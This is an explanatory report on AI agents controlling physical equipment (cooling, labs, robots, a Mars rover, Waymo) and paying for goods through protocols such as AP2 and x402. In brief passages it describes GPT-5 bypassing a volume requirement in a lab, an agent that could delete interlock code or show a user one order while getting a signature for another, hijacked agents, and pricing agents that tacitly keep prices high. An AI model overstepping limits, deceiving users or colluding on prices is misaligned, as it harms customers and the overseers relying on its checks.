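Speed matters less when the process is slow. An office warms up over many minutes, so a language model could choose every valve position itself. A 2023 experiment by Song and colleagues came close to that by using a language model as the heating controller. A cheap controller already does this job well, so a model adds more by making decisions the controller can't, such as letting floor 3 get warmer because the calendar shows nobody will be there on Saturday.

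### What an interlock still blocks

An interlock is a fixed safety rule in equipment that blocks a dangerous state no matter what command arrives or whether an engineer, an agent or an attacker sent it. In a cooling unit, for example, a pressure switch can cut power to the compressor before the pressure gets too high, and another switch can keep the fan from starting while a panel is open.

Interlocks block only the dangers that their designers foresaw, which mostly concern the machine and the people near it. If an agent turns off the cooling in a room full of medicines, the medicines spoil even though the compressor is safe. The building therefore also needs limits based on what each room is for, such as a maximum temperature for the medicine store.

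The agent also must not be able to change or disable an interlock. If the interlock is a few lines in a program that the agent may edit, the agent could delete them while fixing something else. A switch wired directly into the motor's power supply avoids this problem, as does a separate safety controller that the agent's network can't reach. CISA's guidance advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

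### Industrial controllers and OPC UA

Factories, water plants and many large buildings rely on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeatedly read their sensors, run a program and set their outputs. Supervisory software, often called SCADA, collects readings from many controllers and lets operators send them commands. CISA uses the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels, to describe where AI fits.

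| Level | What it contains | CISA's examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small predictive models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Spotting early signs of faults |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models that improve business processes |

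Language models are typically used at the top two levels, according to CISA, and may work on data exported from the equipment. To change a setpoint, an agent at those levels needs a route down to the controllers, and an attacker who takes over the agent can use the same route.

Equipment from different manufacturers often stores its data differently. OPC UA is an open standard for describing that data and exchanging it between industrial systems. A cooling unit's OPC UA server might list a supply air temperature of 19.5, with the unit of measurement, the time of the reading and a status of "good", "uncertain" or "bad". Other software can read the value, subscribe to changes or, with permission, write a new setpoint.

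MCP does a similar job for AI applications, so a developer could build an MCP server that gives an agent tools for reading a few OPC UA values. The developer would have to decide what to pass on. If a tool returns "19.5" without the "bad" status, the agent may order a fan motor because of a broken sensor.

### How Google automated its data-centre cooling

Google gave an AI system direct control of industrial cooling years before language models could use tools. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned, for example, that spreading the load across more equipment could save energy, but they found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without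 manual work.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors and fed them to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checked the settings against its own limits and applied them.

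A five-minute cycle produces up to 288 decisions a day, too many for an operator to examine properly. The system also had a much narrower job than today's agents. Its networks turned sensor readings into predictions and could not take instructions from an email or a manual.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Before changing any setting, the system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those it had low confidence in. The cloud and local systems then both checked the chosen action. While running, the system monitored itself for breaches of the safety constraints and kept the cloud and the site in constant communication. A breach triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state, made gradually to avoid sudden changes to the equipment. A set of conventional rules was ready to take over, and a person could override any AI action.

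Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the conventional rules would then run the cooling, so they didn't have to work out hundreds of settings by hand in an emergency. This fallback makes an override far more useful, because a person can stop the AI before knowing exactly what has gone wrong.

Google reported that its AI system reduced the energy needed for each unit of cooling by 12 per cent when direct control began and by about 30 per cent nine months later, as the system gathered more data. Google averaged the results over twelve months, which evens out the seasons. But it compared them with performance before AI control rather than with a similar site running without AI, so other improvements could account for part of the saving. Google also deliberately gave up some savings by restricting the system to a narrow operating range.

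DeepMind and Google later tried the approach outside their own data centres, at two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, which makes building control systems. In 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. These figures are probably a better guide for an office building than Google's 30 per cent. Gao went on to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial plants. Willow's customers now have to choose whether the AI gives advice or controls equipment directly, as Google did between 2016 and 2018.

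### What language models do in homes and factories

Language models now have several different roles around physical equipment, and "AI-controlled" can describe any of them.

| Setting | What the model does | What controls the movement | Where a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home | Sets a target or switches a device | The thermostat or other device | When choosing which devices to connect |
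| Factory programming | Writes a controller program | A PLC running the program | Before loading the program |
| Protein laboratory | Designs experiments | Laboratory machines running programs that staff wrote | When setting limits and preparing materials |
| Robot dog | Writes and runs programs | Those programs and the robot's own motor control | Before commands run |
| Mars rover | Plans a route | The rover's onboard software | Before NASA sends the route |

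Home Assistant, an open-source home automation program, lets people connect a language model and choose which devices it can control. If someone tells the model they are cold, it can raise the thermostat's target temperature, and the thermostat then runs the heating as usual. The main human check is the owner's choice of devices during setup. Relying mainly on that check is reasonable for lamps, but much less so for the front-door lock.

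In factories, a model can write the program that a programmable logic controller (PLC) runs. An error in the code can repeat every few milliseconds until somebody notices, whereas a wrong setpoint affects only one value. But an engineer can read the program during working hours, test it on a simulator and reject it before it runs on a machine. The model's speed doesn't matter because the model isn't involved when the program runs.

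LLM4PLC, a 2024 research system, combined a language model with tools that check a program's grammar, compile it and test whether it obeys stated rules. The system returned the tools' error messages to the model so it could try again. The share of successful programs rose from 47 to 72 per cent. Today's models write much better code, but a checking tool can still verify a program only against the rules that someone has stated.

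Models can also operate industrial equipment that they haven't seen before. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported that AI models met every objective across eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. Plant owners therefore can't rely on obscure, decades-old equipment to keep an agent out.

### A laboratory that follows a model's recipes

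OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston where machines do most of the work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using the system to find cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells.

GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. A schema checked each design's layout, ingredients and volumes, much like the schema that limits the building agent's temperature requests. Ginkgo's software turned each valid design into instructions for the machines, which mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm (usually for 20 hours) and measured the protein. The results went back to GPT-5, which designed the next round.

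People still prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols the machines ran, because the team wanted GPT-5 to explore recipes rather than debug equipment. GPT-5 therefore chose what to test within limits that people had set, and never controlled a machine directly.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the best published method, which cost $698. Protein yield was up to 27 per cent higher.

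GPT-5 was only partly responsible for this. Results improved markedly in the fourth round, when the team gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the best published method. Staff had also just improved the cell extract and the DNA that carries the protein's instructions. Smith and colleagues didn't compare GPT-5 with scientists or a conventional optimiser using the same laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-5 contributed.

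Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 bypassed a volume requirement and overfilled the wells, so the team added a rule to the schema to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left each well with only two sugars, so it couldn't produce any protein. Both designs had passed the automatic check. The errors wasted some materials and machine time, but the same error rate would be much harder to accept in a process that could injure someone.

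OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls its setup an "AI-driven autonomous lab". That term describes how the experiments were chosen better than how the machines were run. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* controls its laboratory's instruments more directly.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic tested how well its models could help people work with a robot they had never used. In August 2025, eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed.

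That team also nearly ran its robot into the other team. It told the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The event's organiser caught the robot and switched it off. The mistake was human, since the robot had carried out a valid command. A rule that stopped the robot whenever its sensors detected something close ahead might have prevented the problem without relying on somebody standing within reach.

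Anthropic repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without a team. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) compares the total times for the four tasks that both human teams had finished.

| Who did the work | Total time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

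The tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. These are mostly programming problems, and the comparison involves only two small teams who were learning as they went. Still, the model took less than ten minutes to do work that had taken people hours, and it wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball, but its program didn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. People with a handheld controller had managed this by watching where the ball rolled and correcting each push. The model's response time doesn't fully explain the failure, since a program can run a fast loop once the model has written it. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think a current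 model could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let it move on to each new task. This counts as a human checkpoint, but one approved command can start a program that sends the robot many movement commands.

### A route across Mars

A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a rover on Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer it in real time. Human planners normally study images of the ground and mark waypoints for the rover to follow. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave that job to Claude for two drives by the Perseverance rover.

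Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned a drive for a Mars rover. Engineers gave Claude data and experience from earlier drives. Claude examined orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a route, then criticised and revised its plan. It wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation that modelled more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's expected positions and possible hazards.

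Some of the engineers' changes relied on information that Claude didn't have. Ground-level images showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly than orbital images did, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", which fits only the first draft, because people adjusted the plan before sending it.

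Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Its navigation software could steer around obstacles between waypoints, so Claude set the waypoints and the rover drove itself between them. The engineers expect this method to halve their planning time, even with their review. Review makes sense here because a drive takes hours, nothing is lost by waiting, and no one can rescue a stuck rover. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

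### What Waymo's record shows about averages

The language-model cases are too few and too closely supervised to give reliable accident rates. Waymo's driverless cars provide evidence on a much larger scale, although the system that directly controls their steering and braking is specialised for driving rather than a general-purpose agent.

Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over 271 million driverless miles. Its cars were involved in 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but advises caution about the method.

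In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The institute's percentage differs from Waymo's, but the two studies cover different distances and don't count the same crashes. Together they make it hard to argue that Waymo's advantage comes only from its own calculations.

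Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed roadworks. The company had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them the following May (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 reported incidents involving freeway construction zones in April and May. After a recall to update the software, Waymo began to restore freeway rides in late July.

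The problem returned when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), which also reports a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered only California, but Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The ban will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

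The good average and the ban are compatible. Suppose a driving system has one-fifth of the human crash rate on 99.9 per cent of its miles, but ten times the human rate on the rest. Its overall rate is

(0.999 × 0.2) + (0.001 × 10) ≈ 0.21

times the human rate, a reduction of about 79 per cent. The average looks excellent, yet the system is dangerous in exactly the places where it fails. These numbers are invented, but they show how little a rare situation can affect an average.

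Injury statistics also miss some dangerous behaviour. A car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone adds injury-free miles to the record. Freeways probably made up a small share of the 271 million miles, because Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only a few months.

During the May pause, Waymo told Fox Business that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). At that rate, they would have made at least 610,000 passes in April and May, and 13 incidents would be about one in every 47,000 passes. But the daily figure includes zones on ordinary streets, and the incidents happened on freeways, so the failure rate there must have been higher. The ratio also understates the danger to work crews from a car in a closed freeway lane.

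Human drivers also enter roadworks by mistake, but they do so independently. Waymo's cars share software, so if one car misreads a situation, others can misread it too, as the three cars that entered one closure suggest. The same applies to a building agent that a company installs at 500 sites. If it mishandles a power cut or a flooded basement at one site, it may do so at all of them. Six months of good average results would be weak evidence of how it handles such events, so the company would need to test them deliberately.

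### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

CISA's December 2025 guidance advises operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. If they choose AI, the guidance recommends testing it away from live equipment and limiting how far it can control equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem with an active system can get worse before operators notice it.

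When AI is changing how equipment works, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state to decide when a person steps in. It doesn't require a person to approve every setting. For example, an agent might adjust an office's temperature between 22 and 24 degrees by itself, but have to ask an engineer if two sensors give conflicting readings. Google's 2018 system broadly fits this approach. Its operators set the limits and could take over at any time, and conventional automation was ready to replace it, a backup that CISA also recommends.

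CISA prefers designs that send data out of the equipment network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. This works well for a system that predicts when a fan motor will fail, but an agent that changes the temperature needs some access. Its owner should limit that access as much as possible, for example by letting the agent change only a few setpoints. Logs should also record the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its commands from those of a person or an ordinary program.

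CISA also wants staff to keep the skills they would need if the AI failed. It suggests training them to check AI output against evidence such as vibration, voltage and their own senses. For the failing cooling unit, an engineer would still sometimes climb onto the roof and listen to the fan.

The guidance is voluntary. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced further joint guidance on agents in general, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to *CISA and Partners Release Guidance for Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (Snow, 2026), the new guidance recommends limits on what agents may do, and strong oversight and monitoring. The December document is still more specific for anyone connecting an agent to pumps, motors or valves.

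## How agents buy, sell and pay

In the office building with the failing cooling unit, the new fan motor still has to be paid for. Online payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a website. If a purchasing agent places the order at 3 a.m., the supplier can't tell from the order whether the facilities manager wanted the motor, the agent misread its instructions, or an attacker had taken over the agent.

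Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches signed evidence of the user's authority to each purchase. More than 60 companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, supported its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for login standards, announced in April that it would develop standards for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and a proposal from Mastercard.

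### Who signs what

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and the seller checks it. The Payment Mandate covers the money, and the company that holds the user's card details, the seller's payment processor and, if one is involved, the card network all check it.

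Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, while a closed mandate authorises one order at one price.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact order | Limits on a future order |
| When the user approves it | After the agent has filled the basket | Before the agent goes shopping |
| Whose key signs the closed mandates | The user's, or the agent provider's | The agent's |
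| What the checkers receive | Closed mandates | Closed mandates and the open ones behind them |

The user approves the order on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code, not a language model. Otherwise an agent could show the user one order and get their signature for another.

AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key instead of the user's. The supplier then has only the provider's word that the manager agreed, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key the manager controls.

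### A cooling part for at most $400 by Friday

Suppose the manager tells the purchasing agent on Wednesday to buy one FM-220 fan motor for at most $400 by Friday, and then goes on leave. Under AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent turns the request into limits and sends them to the approval screen.
2. The manager reads the limits and confirms them, for example with a face scan. The screen's software signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
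3. On Thursday night the agent finds the motor for $380. The supplier signs a record of the order, including the part and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash of the supplier's record, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
5. The company holding the card details checks the Payment Mandates and issues a payment token for this order.
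6. The supplier checks the Checkout Mandates and sends the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token matches the order. The supplier and the processor then return signed receipts.

The manager takes part only in the second step. In the Payment Mandate, the limits on price and date would look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "USD",
    "max": 40000
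  },
  {
    "type": "payment.execution_date",
    "not_after": "2026-12-11T23:59:59Z"
  }
]
```

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so 40000 means $400, but one of its examples contains 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 400 to mean $400 would limit the agent to $4. Software that read 40000 as dollars would let the agent spend $40,000.

The date is a bigger problem because it limits when the payment happens, while the manager probably wanted the motor to arrive by Friday. AP2's standard limits don't include a delivery date. Developers can define new limits, but the supplier's software would have to support them.

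### What the signatures catch

| What goes wrong | Do the checks stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier charges $430 | Yes | The price exceeds the limit |
| The supplier raises the price from $380 to $395 after the agent signs | Yes | The order no longer matches the hash |
| The basket contains two motors | Yes | The mandate allows one |
| The agent pays $395 when another approved supplier charges $310 | No | Both prices are within the limit |
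| The motor arrives the following Tuesday | No | The agent paid on time |
| The agent listed the wrong model, and the manager didn't notice | No | The order matches the mandate |
| The real fault was a broken temperature sensor | No | The mandate doesn't cover the diagnosis |

The signatures prove only that an order fits what the manager approved, so it can still be a bad purchase. They can also make a bad purchase harder to dispute, because the supplier can show that the manager authorised the model and the price. A manager present at checkout would have seen $395 on the screen and might have asked about other suppliers.

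An open mandate also works poorly for vague requests. Under AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, a limit on items is a list of acceptable product numbers and a quantity. The agent therefore has to work out which motors fit the cooling unit before the manager signs, and a manager who isn't an engineer may approve the list without being able to judge it. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a seller that is unsure whether it can meet the request can force the user to come back and confirm. A person then checks the purchase, but only if the seller's software detects that it might not be able to meet the request.

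The $400 limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the supplier doesn't need to see while setting its price. A supplier who knew the limit would have reason to quote $399. The agent could still mention the limit while bargaining.

The AP2 specification forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second order unless the first was rejected. A hijacked agent could ignore that rule, so the company issuing payment tokens should keep its own record of used mandates. The current version of AP2 also doesn't cover transferring a mandate from one shopping agent to another. If the building agent has the manager's mandate but the purchasing agent places the order, the two companies' developers have to work out the transfer themselves.

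These checks apply only when both the seller and the agent's platform declare support for the mandates, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how AP2 fits into a wider shopping protocol.

### Paying inside a web request

AP2's two mandates and six steps would be excessive for a purchase that costs a cent. Suppose the building agent wants a detailed weather forecast before it changes the cooling. With x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, it could pay for the forecast as part of the request:

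1. The agent asks a weather service for the forecast.
2. The service answers with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay.
4. A "facilitator" checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The service delivers the forecast.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* traces the HTTP 402 status code to 1997, when engineers reserved it for paid web pages. Fixed card fees made small payments uneconomic, and websites turned to advertising. Some blockchains can now settle a payment for a fraction of a cent.

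Usually a developer puts some digital dollars in the agent's wallet, and the agent spends them without asking anyone. The balance is the main limit. An agent with $20 can't lose more than that, but it can spend it all on useless forecasts. The payment record shows that the agent's key signed the payment, but it doesn't show what the owner wanted. AP2 can supply that evidence, and its documentation includes a sample purchase that combines the two protocols.

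### Buying from inside a chat

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for people who shop by talking to an AI assistant. One part of the protocol is a product feed that the seller supplies and the assistant searches. Another handles the basket and checkout, and a third passes on permission to pay. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* explains that the product feed and checkout carry no card details. The guide also requires sellers to return the same result for a safe duplicate request, so an order sent twice should result in only one purchase.

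| | AP2 | x402 | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Proving what a user authorised | Paying for a web request | Connecting an assistant to a seller's checkout |
| Typical purchase | A fan motor | A forecast for a few cents | A fan motor chosen in a chat |
| Main protection for the buyer | Signed limits | A small wallet balance | Approval by the user |

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its first version of buying inside ChatGPT, in September 2025, but only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants went live with it, according to The Keyword. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports that OpenAI found the feature too inflexible and, in March 2026, shifted the underlying protocol's emphasis to helping people find and compare products.

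OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes that check as a Face ID scan. The wallet is initially available only to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro. Because a person must complete each check, an agent can't use the wallet to buy a motor at 3 a.m. while the manager is asleep. AP2 would allow that purchase under an open mandate.

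### How much agents spend

x402 payments appear on public blockchains, so outsiders can count them. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics company Chainalysis. The total number of payments on Base, one such blockchain, had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, up from roughly 1,500 in mid-2025. Over 87 per cent of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

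A payment through x402 doesn't necessarily come from an agent, because an ordinary script can follow the same steps and leave an identical record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to distinguish agent payments from script payments for the analytics company TRM. Hodge first removed payments that looked like tests or self-dealing, including those from addresses paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

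| x402 payments, May 2025 to September 2026 | Value |
|---|---|
| Everything TRM found on three blockchains | $52.7 million |
| What remained after the screening | $25.6 million |
| Probably from agents, on a loose test | About $1.9 million |
| Probably from agents, on a strict test | About $150,000 |

The loose test counts payers whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in price. The strict test also requires activity over several months and either public registration as an agent or payments to more than one seller. Hodge acknowledges that both tests could miss an agent that buys the same forecast at the same price every hour. Even so, the higher estimate is only about $1.9 million, enough to buy about 4,800 fan motors at $400 each.

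Visa, working with the data company Artemis, counted 109.6 million x402 payments up to 21 April 2026, worth $15.0 million in total, after excluding known test activity. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but these totals give an average of about 14 cents. Perhaps most payments are tiny and a few large ones raise the average. A newer protocol from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, to which Visa contributed, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

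Payment counts exaggerate how much agents trade, because an agent that makes 40,000 one-cent payments spends only as much as one that buys a single $400 motor by card. The counts also mostly omit card purchases, which don't appear on a public ledger.

### When both sides send an agent

The payment protocols start after the two sides have agreed on a price. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to test how well agents reach such agreements. Agents for 100 invented customers searched among 300 invented businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors, exchanged messages with them and accepted offers. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models. The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price.

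The strongest models came close to the best possible score when the search tool gave them the right businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results often lowered the score further. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

If real purchasing agents behave this way, suppliers will compete to answer within a second, and the company will get worse motors as a result. The company can fix much of this with ordinary software that collects offers for an hour and shows them to the model in random order. The experiment used invented customers and models from 2025, and newer models may favor early offers less.

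Anthropic tested agents with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). It gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then advertised the items, bargained and closed deals without consulting the employees, who exchanged the goods afterwards. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market, only one of which counted. In some, it randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average, and Opus sold the same item for a few dollars more, a noticeable amount at these prices. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

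The employees with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as the other employees rated theirs, since nobody saw the price that the other model would have obtained. The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the experiment can't establish how large the gap would be between a big supplier and a small building owner. But a manager who looks only at completed purchases couldn't detect such a gap, and a $400 limit would hide it completely. Comparing a sample of purchases with quotes from other suppliers would help.

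### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also use language models to set prices. Economists worry that such models might keep prices high without anyone asking them to cooperate. A common economic model of two competing sellers explains the concern. Suppose a motor costs each seller $100, and customers mostly prefer the cheaper one but have some loyalty. For every 100 potential customers, the profits are roughly these:

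| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $147 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Both charge $193 | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| The first charges $180, the second $193 | $3,900 | $2,700 |

The two sellers together earn the most when both charge $193, but each can earn more for a while by undercutting the other. Ordinary competition pushes both prices towards $147, where neither seller gains by changing its price alone. Prices stay near $193 only if each seller expects a price cut to start a price war.

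In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used GPT-4 agents to set prices for the two sellers in a market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw past prices, its own sales and its own notes, then chose a new price. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions didn't mention cooperation, but prices still settled above the competitive level.

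The wording of the instructions strongly affected the prices agents set. Agents that Fish and colleagues told to put long-run profit first charged more than agents with an added reminder that lower prices usually bring more sales. The first group also expressed more concern about price wars in their notes. A seller could therefore cause high prices with a sentence that looks harmless to a reviewer.

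The market had only two sellers and fixed rules, which makes it easier to keep prices high than it would be among fifty suppliers. But the result is still a problem for competition law. US law prohibits agreements to fix prices but generally allows companies to charge high prices they chose independently. When two agents learn separately not to undercut each other, investigators may find no agreement to prosecute, even though customers pay as if there were one.

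### Who is bound by the deal

Two agents can form a binding contract in the United States. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, a program is an "electronic agent" if someone uses it to act or respond without a person's review. Section 14 allows such agents to form a contract by dealing with each other, even if no individual knew what they did or what terms they reached. The parties to the contract are the businesses using the agents, such as a building company and its supplier, not the software.

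The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts that electronic agents make, if the law can attribute the agent's action to the person it would bind. This usually isn't hard to show when a company sets up an agent to order parts. It is harder if the agent ignores a private $400 limit and orders a motor for $430. The company can argue that the agent had no authority, while the supplier can argue that it couldn't have known about the limit. A signed mandate would help settle this, since AP2 requires someone other than the agent to check the limit before the payment goes through.

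UETA has two rules for errors. The first applies when the parties have agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors. If one side follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the side that followed it can escape the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A company might use this rule against a supplier that agreed to check AP2 mandates but skipped the check.

The second rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A person who types 12 instead of 1 can cancel the order if the seller's system offered no chance to correct the number. An "Are you sure?" page normally provides that chance. To cancel, the person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them.

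The rule on typing errors fits poorly when both sides use agents. If the purchasing agent orders 12 motors by mistake, no person has made a typing error, and it is unclear whether the agent's mistake counts as the manager's. The general law of mistake applies instead, and the outcome often depends on what the other side knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew and upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at roughly 250 times the market price. That approach works for fixed code, but when a language model picks the price itself, there may be no programmer who considered that price.

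UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, but suggest that courts could adapt the definition if artificial intelligence allowed programs to act autonomously. Visa says the user, the platform running the agent, the company that built the model or the merchant might be the one who should pay for a wrong purchase, and finds no clear precedent for choosing among them. It adds that the rules for reversing card payments assume a single identifiable order placed at human speed. The manager may be able to return the motor, but if the supplier's agent has already paid a wholesaler's agent, and that agent has paid a courier's, there may be no settled way to reverse those payments.

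## What human approval catches and what software puts in its place

A payment that nobody can reverse is a good reason to ask a person first. If the facilities manager has to approve the fan motor before the purchasing agent can pay, the manager may notice that the order is for 12 motors instead of one. The manager may also know something no system has recorded, such as that a contractor replaced the motor last week. If something looks wrong, the manager can refuse. Even a slow answer can help, because by morning another reading may show that the temperature sensor is faulty. The company also knows afterwards who agreed to the purchase.

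Only some of these benefits depend on the manager paying attention. A manager who approves a purchase carelessly catches no errors and adds no context, but their name still goes on the record. The approval step can therefore keep someone answerable for purchases even after it stops preventing bad ones.

### What people add when they step in

Anthropic sampled 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and had Claude sort them by reason. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), and less often to get approval for an action (11 per cent).

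People also seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of its permission prompts. A rejected plan may not be dangerous, since the user may prefer another approach. But a manager can more easily disagree with a plan to "replace the fan motor because the air is too warm" than with a request to open a supplier's price list.

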